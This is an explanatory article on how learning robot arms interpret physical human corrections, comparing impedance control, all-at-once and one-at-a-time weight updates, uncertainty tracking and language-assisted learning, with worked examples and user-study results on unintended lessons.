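# Correcting a learning robot: unintended lessons and how to undo them

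## What does a learning robot do with a correction?

People who work or live alongside a robot can often see that it is about to do something wrong, and they step in by pushing its arm aside, taking over the controls, or telling it to keep a cup level. In robotics, a correction is any human input meant to change what the robot is doing. Many robots give way for a moment and then carry on as before. A learning robot also changes its later behaviour, so the person may not have to repeat the correction. But the change may go further than the person meant, or in a different direction.

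*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot arm that is moving someone's coffee mug from a cabinet to a table but carrying it too high. The person can see that the mug would break if it slipped from that height, so they push the end of the arm down towards the table by hand, and the arm yields. What the arm does after the person lets go depends on how its engineers programmed it to treat the push.

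### Impedance control

Most commonly, the mug goes back up. Under impedance control, which the engineer Neville Hogan proposed in 1985, the arm behaves as though a spring and a damper held it to its planned path. At every moment a simple version of the controller computes

torque = K × (planned position − actual position) + B × (planned velocity − actual velocity)

K is the stiffness, which sets how hard the motors pull for a given displacement. With a low K, a person can move the arm easily by hand. B is the damping, which resists sudden changes of speed. While the person presses, the arm settles below the planned path, where their force balances the spring's. When they let go, the spring pulls the arm back to the path. The plan hasn't changed, so anyone who wants the mug low has to keep pressing until it reaches the table.

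The method is safe and lets the person feel where the arm is trying to go. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a longer account of the same project, calls it the most prevalent approach to physical contact between people and robots, and it is still widely used. *Hierarchical Admittance-Impedance Control for Mobile Manipulator Load Transfer* (Xu, Sandakalum and colleagues, 2026) builds it into a mobile arm that helps a person carry a suitcase. The person's push shifts the point the spring pulls toward, so the suitcase stays where the person guides it. The arm no longer springs back, but it has learned nothing about the job, because the design includes no learning.

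### Two ways to learn from a correction

Bajcsy and colleagues assume that people mostly push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong. If so, the robot should use the push to correct whatever led it to prefer its path, not just the path itself.

In their robot, that something is an objective: a score which the robot tries to make as high as possible. The score adds up features, which are measurable aspects of the motion such as the cup's tilt or its distance from the table. Each feature has a weight, a number saying how much it counts. For a trajectory ξ, meaning the whole planned movement from start to goal, the task part of the score is

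R(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + θₙΦₙ(ξ)

where each Φ is the total of one feature along the trajectory and each θ is its weight. (The full objective also subtracts a penalty for human effort, so that the robot does not come to rely on being pushed.) Planning software searches for the trajectory with the best score. In a simulation by Losey and colleagues, a robot whose objective counted only the length of the path carried the cup in a straight line. Once closeness to the table has enough weight, the best trajectory sags towards the table and no hand has to hold it there.

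When a person pushes, the robot compares the features of its planned path with those of the path the push suggests, adjusts the weights accordingly, and plans again. Impedance control still acts like a spring, but it now pulls the arm toward the new trajectory.

A simpler method is to bend the path where the person pushed the robot and leave the objective alone. Losey and colleagues simulated that as well, with a robot that carried coffee over a laptop. Each push bent the path locally, and the bends added up slowly. The robot that adjusted its weights replanned the whole movement, and after four corrections it kept clear of the laptop unaided. An objective also applies in places where the person never corrected the robot. A robot corrected to move closer to one table will also move closer to a second, and a mistaken weight will carry over in the same way.

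Weights like these are few, and an engineer can look up what each one means. Neural networks are much harder to interpret. Such a network serves as the robot's policy, the rule that turns what the robot senses into actions. In *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the policy takes in camera images and readings of the robot's posture and puts out sixteen steps of movement, of which the robot performs eight before the policy runs again. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a much larger policy network that also takes a written instruction. In *π*0.6* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence presents a VLA that makes espresso, folds laundry and assembles boxes. It builds on a vision-language model with five billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and there is no reason to expect any one of them to represent the height of a mug.

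Networks of this sort learn from takeovers, in which a person temporarily replaces the robot's actions with their own. The developers add the recordings to the training data and retrain the network, so it changes much later than the weight-adjusting robot, which changes during the movement that the person is correcting. In the real-world trials of Smith and colleagues, trained demonstrators supervised fifteen runs for each round of retraining. Anything the network learned from the first run could not affect its behaviour until the round was over, and by then the demonstrator might well have forgotten the details.

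Some systems combine a policy with an objective. *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) in effect adds a small objective to a large policy. It leaves the VLA's parameters frozen and stores each kind of correction alongside them as a separate cost, with a condition that determines when the cost applies. One cost might penalise tilting a mug, but only while the robot is setting the mug down. The VLA proposes several possible movements, and the system picks the one with the lowest cost. Five to eight corrections per task raised the robot's average progress on real tasks to 61.0%, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method.

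### How a correction differs from a demonstration

Robots also learn from demonstrations, in which a person shows them a task from start to finish. A correction differs from a demonstration in where it begins and in what the robot can learn from it, but a good deal of earlier research treated corrections as short demonstrations.

Corrections are valuable largely because they begin in a situation the robot's own actions led to, whereas demonstrations begin wherever the person chooses. According to Physical Intelligence, demonstrations alone leave a robot unreliable because a small error by the policy creates a situation slightly unlike anything in the training data, where the policy is likely to make a bigger error. When a person takes over, the robot gets an example from exactly that situation. The company cautions that what a robot can learn from a takeover is limited by how well the person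 judges when to step in and how well they then steer.

A correction reveals something narrower. Someone who grabs a tipping mug wants to prevent a spill and may take any route that does so. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, points out that the corrected movement may be only an acceptable recovery, better than what the robot was about to do but short of what the person would ideally want. Wang's method therefore assumes only that the corrected stretch is better than the stretch it replaced. On a set of 876 corrections from 120 people, these comparisons were particularly effective for working out which goal the person had in mind. So a robot can learn from a correction without copying it as a model of good behaviour.

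Even a comparison doesn't show why the corrected stretch was better. The person who lowered the mug may also have slowed it, tilted it and pulled it closer to their chest. Bahety and colleagues consider the movement alone ambiguous for this reason, so they also ask the person to describe the correction in words.

This ambiguity causes unintended learning, which is a lasting change in the robot's objective or policy that the person correcting it did not intend. Losey and colleagues distinguish it from what they call an unintended correction, a physical mistake such as accidentally turning a cup while pressing it towards the table. If the robot treats the turn as intentional and adjusts the weight on the cup's orientation, it has learned something unintended. With an impedance-controlled arm, the effect of the same accidental turn disappears within seconds.

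In the experiments on robots that adjust weights, a lesson usually has to last only until the end of the current task, and Bajcsy and colleagues leave open when a learned objective should carry over to new tasks. A retrained network keeps its lesson until someone changes the network again.

### What can need undoing

Undoing means removing the effect of a wrong lesson by any means. The person can give further corrections (re-correction). An engineer can return the robot to a saved earlier version of its weights or parameters (rollback), or alter a trained network so that chosen data or a chosen behaviour loses its influence, without retraining it from scratch (unlearning). All of these act on the robot's learned state, but a person may also want to restore the robot's motion or the physical world.

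Suppose a push lowers the mug but also tips it, spilling coffee onto the laptop, and the robot takes the tilt for a preference. Straightening the arm by hand corrects the motion. But if the robot learns nothing from that second push, it will tip the mug again once the hand is gone, because its weights still favour the tilt. Restoring the weights stops the tilting but can't undo the spill. Some other changes to the world are reversible. For example, when flattened boxes stick together and Physical Intelligence's robot picks up several at once, it has to put the extra ones back.

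Under impedance control, a robot moves back on its own after a correction and learns nothing that might need repair. A learning robot lacks this advantage, so its learning needs to provide some other benefit to make up for it.

### Learning against impedance control

In their first user study, Bajcsy and colleagues compared a learning mode with an impedance mode on a JACO2, a robot arm with seven joints. The software was the same in both modes, except that the weights never changed in impedance mode. Ten people aged 18 to 34 from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds, used the arm in both modes, and the researchers balanced the order of the modes across participants.

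After a warm-up, participants did three tasks in which the robot carried a cup with the wrong objective. It ignored the cup's tilt in one task, carried the cup too high above the table in another, and passed over a laptop in the third. Each movement lasted 15 seconds, and each participant tried every task twice in each mode. Because the researchers could not observe what a participant privately wanted, they set the correct objective themselves. They showed participants the robot's original path and the desired one, and asked them to produce the desired behaviour while pushing the robot as little as possible.

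Learning reduced people's total effort (F(1,116) = 86.29), their time in contact with the arm (F(1,116) = 75.52) and how far the cup's motion departed from the ideal on the feature that needed correcting (F(1,116) = 21.85), with p below 0.0001 for all three. An F value compares the variation that a factor explains with the variation left over, so a value near 1 would suggest no effect.

The savings in effort and time are partly due to the choice of comparison. An impedance-controlled arm is designed to return to its planned path, even when that path is wrong, so the user has to hold it off for as long as the error lasts. Almost any sensible learning method would do better. The task cost is stronger evidence for learning, because a determined participant could have kept the impedance arm on the right path by pushing the whole way, yet the motion was still closer to the ideal when the robot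 learned.

Participants rated the robot higher with learning than with impedance control. On seven-point scales, their rating of how well it understood the task rose from 1.70 to 5.10, how little effort it demanded from 1.25 to 5.10, and collaboration from 1.80 to 4.80.

Bajcsy and colleagues had also expected people to find the learning robot more predictable, but the study found no significant difference. Average ratings for how easy it was to anticipate the robot's response to a correction were 4.90 for impedance control and 4.70 for learning (p = 0.82). Ratings for how surprising the response was averaged 3.10 and 3.70 (p = 0.37). With only ten participants, the study could have missed a modest difference in either direction, so it doesn't show that the two modes are equally predictable. The comments are more informative. One praised the robot for quickly working out what mattered. Another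 described how a hard enough push sometimes made the robot "fall into another mode", after which it did things correctly. The person who wrote this could tell that the robot had changed but apparently not what had changed in it, and would have trouble noticing if it had learned the wrong lesson.

People did marginally better with the impedance arm on their second attempt but no better with the learning arm. This weakly suggests that the impedance arm is easier to get used to, though the overall effect of a second attempt was not significant.

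The study is a weak test of unintended learning, which it was not designed to measure. The engineers chose the relevant features in advance, and each task used only two, one for the speed or length of the movement and one for whatever the participant had to correct. Losey and colleagues note that a single weight was enough to describe the preference in each task. A participant who pushed the cup down and tilted it by accident could not teach the robot anything about tilt, because the robot had no weight for tilt in that task. A robot in a real kitchen would need weights for the tilt, the table, the laptop and the person's body at once, and a single push on the arm can change all of them.

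## How does one push teach more than the person meant?

A robot arm can measure how hard someone pushes it, but not what they want. Its behavior depends on a set of weights, and only the person knows which weights would produce the behavior they want. Losey and colleagues therefore treat those weights as hidden and each push as noisy evidence about them. The robot has to update its weights from this evidence while it is still moving, which requires several shortcuts. These shortcuts leave it unable to tell a deliberate change from an accidental one.

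### From the push to the new weights

The method starts from a model of how people push. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that the better a push turns out by the person's own objective, the more likely the person is to make it:

P(push | θ) ∝ exp(Q)

θ is the person's weights, and Q is the score the movement would get under those weights if the robot acted optimally after the push. The exponential allows for imperfect pushes but makes very bad ones unlikely. If the robot treated pushes as random knocks, each push would be equally likely whatever the weights, so the robot could learn nothing from pushes.

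The robot keeps only its single best estimate of the weights and plans as if that estimate were correct. It doesn't track how uncertain the estimate is, and it never moves just to learn more about the weights. In principle, it could keep a probability for every possible set of weights and use them all in planning, but according to Losey and colleagues, existing solvers are too slow for this. They could not find an exact solution within a second even for a toy problem with a four-dimensional state, and an arm with seven joints needs fourteen numbers for its joint positions and speeds alone.

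Working out Q for each candidate θ is slow as well. The researchers avoid this by converting the push into a whole path that the person would presumably have preferred, the intended path. A path here lists the position of every joint from start to finish, so it determines the cup's tilt as well as its height. The robot guesses the intended path by bending the planned one:

intended path = planned path + μ A⁻¹ U

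U contains the push at the present moment and zeros at all others. The number μ sets how far the path bends, and the matrix A⁻¹ spreads the bend over neighbouring moments so that the arm follows a smooth curve. This step assumes the person wanted the change to extend beyond the moment of the push, in the shape the engineer built into A.

Once the robot has two complete paths, the model of the person becomes

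P(intended path | θ) ≈ exp(R(intended) − R(planned) − λ‖intended − planned‖²)

R is the weighted sum of features, and the last term reflects the assumption that people do not push further than they need to. The robot ought to compare the intended path with every other path the person might have wanted. R(planned) comes from approximating that comparison using only paths near the robot's own plan, which is more reasonable for a gentle push than for a large one.

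Two more assumptions complete the derivation. The robot starts out believing that the true weights lie near its initial weights θ₀, with the same variance α for each weight. It also treats successive pushes as independent pieces of evidence. Li and Canberk (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, drop the independence assumption and let the robot interpret a series of corrections together, and people in their experiments conveyed their objectives best that way. With independence, the most probable weights are those that maximise

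θ · Σ(Φ(intended) − Φ(planned)) − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2α

where Φ is the list of feature totals along a path and the sum runs over all the pushes so far. The first part favours weights that put the intended paths as far ahead of the planned ones as possible. On its own it would drive the weights to infinity, so the second part holds them near their starting values. Setting the derivative to zero gives a rule that the robot can apply at each moment of contact:

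new weights = old weights + α × (features of intended path − features of planned path)

Losey and colleagues call this all-at-once learning, because it changes the weight of every feature that differs between the two paths. The step size α is the variance from the robot's initial belief, so a robot that is less sure of its starting weights changes them more after each push.

The rule has a plus sign when the objective is written as a reward, where a higher score is better. *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections* (Zhang and Dragan, 2018) uses a cost instead, where lower is better, so its version of the rule has a minus sign but teaches the robot the same lesson.

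The shortcuts slow learning only slightly. Losey and colleagues simulated a cup-carrying task small enough for a fuller method that keeps a probability for each possible value of the weight. They measured regret, or how far the robot's movement falls short of the best possible score. When the simulated person's pushes matched the model's assumptions, normalised regret was 0.55 for the fuller method and 0.62 for the fast one. But the task had only one unknown weight, so the robot could not have credited a push to the wrong weight.

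### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A robot is carrying a cup. Its objective has a table feature, which increases as the cup gets closer to the table, and a cup feature, which increases as the cup becomes more upright. At first the objective rewards only keeping the cup upright. Someone pushes the arm down towards the table and accidentally tips the cup a little. The step size is 0.5.

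| | Table | Cup upright |
|---|---|---|
| Old weight | 0 | 1.0 |
| Feature change caused by the push | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Change in weight (0.5 × feature change) | +0.30 | −0.15 |
| New weight | 0.30 | 0.85 |

The person wanted the 0.30 and got it, but they also taught the robot to give less priority to keeping the cup upright, which they did not want.

The rule goes wrong because it assumes that the person meant every difference between the two paths. The robot can't tell this person from someone who wanted the cup low and didn't mind a tilt, perhaps because the cup was empty. That second person could have pushed in exactly the same way, and for them 0.85 would be a step in the right direction.

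Losey and colleagues also assume that the intended path is always an improvement by the person's own standards. Suppose the person's true weights are 0.4 for the table and 1.0 for the cup. By those weights, the push made the movement slightly worse, because the gain in height did not make up for the tilt (0.4 × 0.6 − 1.0 × 0.3 = −0.06). Wang's more cautious assumption, that a correction is merely better than what it replaced, fails here too. For a weighted sum like this one, it would imply that the table weight is more than half the cup weight, but 0.4 is less than half of 1.0.

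The model allows for human error only in the score of the whole path, so it cannot treat a push as less reliable evidence about one feature than about another. An engineer who expects clumsy pushes can reduce the step size. With a step size of 0.25, the weights become 0.15 and 0.925. This halves both the accidental lesson and the intended one, so the person will have to push for longer.

Pushing for longer is also risky, because the robot repeats the update at every timestep while the person's hand is on the arm. Three updates with identical differences would take the weights to 0.90 and 0.55. In practice, the robot replans after each update and the differences change, but a push that keeps tipping the cup will keep lowering the weight on the cup's angle.

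### Where the accidental changes come from

Some unintended lessons come from the mechanics of the arm. A downward push on the robot's hand turns several joints at once, and the cup it holds tilts unless those rotations cancel out. To lower the cup cleanly, a person has to press down and control its angle at the same time, on a moving machine they may never have touched. Losey and colleagues show such an accidental tilt on the JACO2. *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, reprints the researchers' acknowledgement that real users' corrections don't isolate exactly what was wrong.

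The bending rule can add changes that the person's hand never made. Losey and O'Malley (2017) designed the rule, in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, to make an arm pleasant to guide. A force at one moment smoothly reshapes the next stretch of the path, without any jump in the force the person feels, and the path rejoins the original after a fixed interval. They chose the shape partly because it resembles natural human motion. Their robot learned no objective, so a poor guess about the later part of the stretch had no effect on its weights. Bajcsy and colleagues used the same guess as evidence of what the person wants. Each feature is a total along the whole path, so a momentary tilt counts as a tilt over the entire bent stretch.

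How much the rule adds depends on how widely it spreads the push. Zhang and Dragan compared several choices of A. With the simplest, only the point the person touched moves, and the path jerks out to it and back. A choice that penalises changes in velocity spreads the correction over the whole path, fading steadily towards the fixed start and goal. They tested these in 25 simulated scenes for each combination of the number of object types and the number of objects per type. With wide spreading, the robot learned faster in simple scenes, but in cluttered ones it was more likely to change the weights of features unrelated to the correction, because a path bent away from one object can swing towards another.

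In each round of these tests, the simulated person moved one point of the path to exactly where it belonged, but the robot still learned the wrong things from its own guess about the rest of the path. More precise corrections would therefore not be enough to prevent unintended learning.

Narrow spreading doesn't always help either. Zhang and Dragan also had people correct a real JACO2 arm carrying a cup near a laptop. Smooth, wide bends often matched what people had in mind better than moving a single point, especially in uncluttered scenes. The robot also learned a more accurate objective from them. An engineer has to choose A before knowing which kind of scene the robot will meet. Researchers on the same project switched A from a rule based on acceleration in 2017 to one based on velocity in the later account.

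Features can also be correlated because of how a room is laid out. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it further from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. The person may accept the longer path to protect the laptop, but the all-at-once rule would treat the longer path as something they like. Losey and colleagues held the weight on path length fixed in their simulations, which rules out this mistake.

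Ngui and colleagues tested how hard it is to separate such features. They placed a cup beside a laptop and gave several neural networks example movements that led away from the laptop, the only object the robot needed to avoid. Every network learned to avoid the area around both objects. When the researchers kept the robot's motion the same and moved the laptop instead, one of the networks learned something close to the right answer. The researchers generated the examples themselves, so the original failure came from information missing in the movements rather than from clumsy demonstrations.

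This assumes that the robot has a feature for what the person cares about. If it has none, the rule attributes the push to the features it does have. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) proposes that a robot should learn less from corrections that its features explain badly.

### Why the error lasts and spreads

When a push accidentally tilts the cup, an arm that merely yields soon loses the tilt, and a robot that only bends its path keeps the tilt only until the path rejoins the original. But if the robot responds by giving less weight to keeping the cup upright, it plans the whole remaining movement with that lower weight. It may then tip the cup to take a shorter route around a laptop a metre further on, where nobody touched the robot. Anyone who tries to straighten the cup there will feel the arm pull back towards the tilt.

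How far the effect of a push spreads depends on what the robot adjusts. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, describe a single learning rule that can adjust either individual points or general features of the path. A push changes everything that follows only when the rule adjusts features. Losey and O'Malley found that their method coped well with noisy corrections, but that methods without learning eventually did better when the robot was adjusting seriously unsuitable quantities.

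The error also lasts, because the rule never discounts old corrections. The current weights are the initial weights plus α times the sum of all the feature differences so far, so an accident in the first second counts as much as a deliberate push in the tenth. While nobody touches the arm, the intended and planned paths are identical, so the difference is zero and the weights don't change. To restore the cup weight in the worked example, the person would have to produce a difference of +0.3 in the cup feature, preferably without changing the table weight.

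To measure how much extra work this can cause, Losey and colleagues simulated a person who wanted the robot to carry a cup closer to the table and had no preference about its distance from their body. When this person pushed perfectly, the all-at-once rule worked just as well as a rule that updates only the feature that changed most. When the researchers made the pushes noisy, with a tendency to pull the robot towards the person's body, the person had to correct the all-at-once robot during 5.24 timesteps on average, compared with 3.56 for the other rule. Early in the movement the person accidentally taught the all-at-once robot that its distance from their body mattered, and they spent much of the second half struggling to undo it. Because the researchers built in the pull, these figures show how much extra correction such mistakes cause, not how often real people make them.

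## Does it help if the robot learns only one thing from each correction?

When someone lowers a cup and tips it by accident, the all-at-once rule changes the weights for both the table and the tilt. Losey and colleagues propose one-at-a-time learning instead. At each timestep during contact, the robot finds the feature that the push changed most and updates only that feature's weight. The person can still correct several things in one movement, because the robot can pick a different feature at the next timestep.

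### How the robot picks a feature

The method assumes that people mean to change only one thing at any given moment. Suppose a person wants a different weight for feature i and pushes perfectly. Their push should then change the features in the same proportions as a small change in that weight would, once the robot had replanned its path. Call this list of changes Jᵢ, and call the changes that the real push caused Δ. Real pushes follow Jᵢ only roughly, so Losey and colleagues use the model

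P(Δ | i) ∝ exp(|Jᵢ · Δ|)

and the robot picks the feature that makes this probability highest. The absolute value allows for a person who wants the weight to go down.

Calculating Jᵢ during a push is too slow, because the robot would have to work out how its best path shifts with each weight. The researchers therefore assume that each weight mostly affects its own feature. Jᵢ then becomes a list with a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else, and the robot only has to find the feature that changed most.

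This shortcut ignores side effects. Carrying a cup closer to the table may also make the path longer, so someone whose push does both may only want the cup closer to the table. The full calculation accounts for this, but the shortcut updates only the weight for whichever changed more. If that was the path length, the robot updates the wrong weight.

In the earlier worked example, the push changed the table feature by +0.6 and the cup feature by −0.3. A one-at-a-time robot updates only the table weight, which becomes 0.30, while the cup weight stays at 1.0, as the person wanted. But a clumsier person might change the table feature by +0.3 and the cup feature by −0.6. The robot then updates only the cup weight, which falls to 0.70, while the table weight stays at 0, so it learns only from the accidental change.

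| Weights after the push (table, cup) | Table +0.6, cup −0.3 | Table +0.3, cup −0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 0.30, 0.85 | 0.15, 0.70 |
| One-at-a-time | 0.30, 1.0 | 0, 0.70 |

After the clumsy push, the robot that learns one thing at a time is worse off than the one that learns everything at once. Both have the same wrong cup weight, but the all-at-once robot has at least begun to learn about the table. Learning one thing at a time removes an accidental change only if that change is smaller than the intended one.

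Which change is bigger depends on how the engineer scales the features. If the engineer measured closeness to the table over a range three times as wide, the first push would change the table feature by +0.2 instead of +0.6. The tilt feature would still change by −0.3, so the robot would wrongly learn about the cup instead of the table. With all-at-once learning, a poor choice of scale makes some lessons too strong or too weak, but it can't eliminate any of them. Losey and colleagues normalise their features to have the same sensitivity, but someone still has to decide how many degrees of tilt are equivalent to a centimetre of height.

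### The 2018 user study

The researchers compared the two rules in a user study they first published in 2018. Twelve members of the Berkeley community, aged 18 to 30, corrected a JACO2 arm that took a cup from them and put it on a table. Eleven had technical backgrounds, and none had used this robot before. The robot's objective had three features: the length of the path, the cup's distance from the table and the cup's angle. In one task, only the weight on distance from the table was wrong, so the robot carried the cup too high. In the other, the robot also held the cup at the wrong angle. Each participant did both tasks with both rules, and the researchers balanced the order.

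The researchers set the correct objective themselves, as in their first study. They also told participants which features the robot knew about, which rule it was using and how the two rules differed. They wanted to reduce how much participants had to work out during the task. They did not tell anyone to correct one thing at a time.

One-at-a-time learning reduced the number of updates that moved a weight in the wrong direction, for both the cup weight (F(1,81) = 44.91) and the table weight (F(1,81) = 22.02; both p < 0.0001). The benefit did not depend significantly on the task. Results for what the robot had learned by the end were less consistent.

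| One-at-a-time compared with all-at-once | Only the table weight wrong | Table and cup weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and correct weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Regret of the final learned path | No improvement | Lower |
| Final error in the cup's angle | Smaller | Smaller |
| Final error in the distance from the table | Larger | Smaller |

The first row comes from a dot product, which multiplies each learned weight by the correct one and adds the results. One-at-a-time learning scored higher overall (F(1,81) = 29.86), mainly because of the task with two wrong weights. A dot product also rises when the learned weights are simply larger, so the lower regret in that task is better evidence that the robot had learned the right thing.

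When only the table weight was wrong, one-at-a-time learning protected the cup weight, which had been right from the start, but was worse at teaching the robot about the table (p < 0.001). Losey and colleagues found this surprising. One likely reason is that, for any push, the one-at-a-time rule never changes the table weight more than the all-at-once rule, and doesn't change it at all if the cup tilts more. Participants did not push significantly longer or harder with one rule than the other, so the table weight may not have moved far enough.

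When two weights are wrong, correcting one under the all-at-once rule can also disturb the other. Straightening the cup can change the table weight, and lowering it can change the cup weight. In that task, the all-at-once robot's weights became less similar to the correct ones partway through, which the researchers take as a sign that participants had taught the robot something wrong and had to undo it.

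One-at-a-time learning improved the objective the robot had at the end, but the study did not show that it saves people work. Interaction time and force did not differ significantly between the rules, although in the researchers' simulation of a person with noisy pushes, one-at-a-time learning cut the number of corrected timesteps by about a third. The rules also did not differ overall in the regret of the arm's actual movement, part of which participants steered by hand. The better objective would matter more if the robot used it for another task, which the researchers did not test.

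The original abstract, reprinted by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), states that people teaching one feature at a time perform better, "especially in tasks that require changing multiple features". This slightly overstates the benefit, since the results for a single feature were mixed. Losey and colleagues expect most real tasks to require several corrections, which would favour their one-feature rule. That seems right for a new robot with a poor objective, but after weeks of corrections from its owner, a robot may have only one fault left, and then the benefit is uncertain.

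### What the participants noticed

Participants answered ten survey questions on a seven-point scale after each of the four combinations of task and rule. They rated one-at-a-time learning higher on the four questions about whether the robot had correctly updated what they wanted to change and left the rest alone (F(1,33) = 5.09, p = 0.031). On three other questions, they reported less need with one-at-a-time learning to undo a correction, make a correction just to fix an earlier one, or re-teach something the robot had known at the start (F(1,33) = 10.35, p < 0.01), which agrees with the count of wrong-direction updates.

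One-at-a-time learning made no significant difference to whether participants felt they had successfully taught the robot the task, or to how easy they found it to undo a wrong lesson. The survey measured ease with two questions, one about how difficult undoing was and one about how easy it was to re-correct the robot. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer questions meant to capture the same thing, was only 0.66 for this pair, compared with 0.84 for the questions on correct updates and 0.93 for those on undoing. The researchers judged the pair too unreliable to combine and analysed each question separately. So people noticed fewer wrong lessons with one-at-a-time learning, but there is no good evidence that they found the remaining ones easier to fix.

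The study told participants which rule was running, which makes their ratings harder to interpret. Someone told that the robot learns one thing per correction may expect fewer mistakes and so report fewer. They may also push more carefully, correcting the height first and then the angle. The study therefore tested the rule together with an explanation of it, which a visitor correcting a robot in someone's home won't have heard. The researchers counted wrong-direction updates from the robot's weights, so expectations alone can't explain the difference in those counts, but more careful pushing could have contributed to it.

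The study also had a narrow sample of twelve people, nearly all with technical training. Its three features were easy to understand, and Losey and colleagues acknowledge that real objectives will have more features, some of them unintuitive. With twenty features, ignoring all but one would block many accidental lessons, but there would also be a greater chance that the feature that changes the most is one the person never thought about.

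### Asking the person which feature they meant

A robot can listen to what the person says while pushing it, instead of guessing what they mean from the size of the change. In *QuickLAP*, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues use a large language model to identify which features the person's words refer to. A second call to a language model estimates how much each of those features' weights should change and how confident the robot can be in that estimate. The robot then combines these changes with those suggested by the push. The words largely determine the new weight when they clearly specify a change, and the push counts for more when they are vague. The weights of features the person didn't mention hardly change.

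This would help with the clumsy push in the worked example. If the person said "lower" while tipping the cup, a robot that used the words only to select features would change the table weight to 0.15 and leave the cup weight at almost exactly 1.0, even though the tilt was twice as large as the intended change.

Abi Nader and colleagues tested this limited version in simulation, and the results suggest that picking the right feature isn't always enough. They measured the error between the learned and correct weights after scaling both to the same overall size. In a task where an arm carried an object around an obstacle, selecting features reduced the error only from 0.1018 to 0.1000. The full method, which also used the suggested changes, reduced it to 0.0444. Selection helped more in a driving simulation with a traffic cone and a puddle, where the error fell from 0.5941 to 0.3034, but the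 full method reduced it to 0.0761. The simulated people used phrases fairly close to the robot's features, which made the language model's task easier.

Real people were less precise. In one study, fifteen non-experts drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any one feature. One told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it. The full method still had a lower error than learning from steering alone (0.46 against 0.58, p = 0.040). Participants also found it easier to understand (3.83 against 2.03, p = 0.023), but not significantly easier to use. The study didn't include a robot that only selected features, or one that learned one feature at a time.

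In these studies, processing speech also took roughly three to six seconds, a large part of a 15-second movement like those in the first JACO2 study. Recording took about a second, transcription one or two more, and each of the two language model calls between 0.4 and 1.5 seconds. Abi Nader and colleagues say faster models could bring the delay below one second.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

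In one-at-a-time learning, the robot either updates a weight or leaves it unchanged. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, instead let the robot update all its weights and track its uncertainty about each one. In their example, a person pushes the robot's arm away from a laptop, which also moves it away from a nearby table. A robot that keeps a single best estimate will avoid both from then on. A robot that tracks its uncertainty can be confident about the laptop but remain unsure about the table.

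They do this with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The hidden quantity is the person's weights, and the measurements are the features of the corrected path. The update looks like the all-at-once rule with the step size α replaced by a matrix K, called the gain:

K = (P + M)Hᵀ [H(P + M)Hᵀ + N]⁻¹

P is the robot's current uncertainty about the weights, M allows for the person changing their mind slightly between corrections, and N is the noise in the corrections. H describes how the features of the best path change with each weight, so it includes the side effects that the one-at-a-time shortcut leaves out. The robot updates P after each correction, and P normally shrinks as evidence accumulates.

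An engineer can set N separately for each feature to reflect that people often tilt a cup by accident but rarely misjudge its height. In a simplified case where each weight affects only its own feature, by one unit per unit of weight, and M is zero, the gain for each feature is P / (P + N). With P at 1 for both features, and N at 1 for the table and 3 for the cup, the gains are 0.5 and 0.25. The clumsy push would then give weights of 0.15 for the table and 0.85 for the cup, compared with 0 and 0.70 for one-at-a-time learning. The robot still learns from the accident, but less, and it also learns about the table. The engineer would have to know in advance which features people tend to disturb.

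Losey and O'Malley also use the uncertainty to decide what the robot does next. While it is learning, it can choose a starting position or a virtual scene in which a correction would be most informative. If it is unsure about the table, it starts nearer the table, so that the person has a reason to show what they want there. When nobody is available to correct it, it can plan cautiously, taking its best estimate and the weights one standard deviation to either side, and planning for the least favourable of these. In the example, it would stay away from the table altogether, which is a safe response to an ambiguous lesson but may be the opposite of what the person wants.

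Losey and O'Malley tested the learning in simulations with 48 arrangements of the laptop, the table and the robot's starting position. The simulated person always moved the worst point of the path towards where it should have been. These corrections did not fit the filter's assumptions about noise, but the filter still learned faster than a rule with a single step size. Choosing informative scenes helped most when the robot already knew one weight well and not the other. The tests included no real people and no comparison with one-at-a-time learning. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* also points out that tracking uncertainty helps a robot judge which of its possible objectives is right, but not whether any of them is.

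### Waiting or comparing

A robot can also avoid some accidental lessons by waiting to learn until the person has finished correcting it. Li and Canberk describe earlier methods that do this, learning only from the final path. If the person tips the cup and then straightens it, the final path may show little or no tilt. But the robot can't use what it learns until the next time it does the task, so the person has to fix the whole current movement by hand.

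Mehta and Losey, in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, learn from comparisons between paths. Their robot has no list of features. A neural network gives each state a score, and the score R of a stretch of movement is the sum over its states. The probability that stretch A is better than stretch B is

P(A better than B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

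Training adjusts the network to score the corrected stretch higher than the stretch it replaced. The robot also makes many copies of the correction with slight, smooth random bends, and trains the network to score the original correction higher than these copies.

Comparing a correction with altered copies makes the robot learn more from it. If the person tipped the cup by accident, some copies will hold it more upright, and the network learns that those are worse. Mehta and Losey explicitly assume that a correction shows the right way to do that part of the task. Random accidents may cancel out over several corrections, but a tilt that the arm's mechanics produce every time will not.

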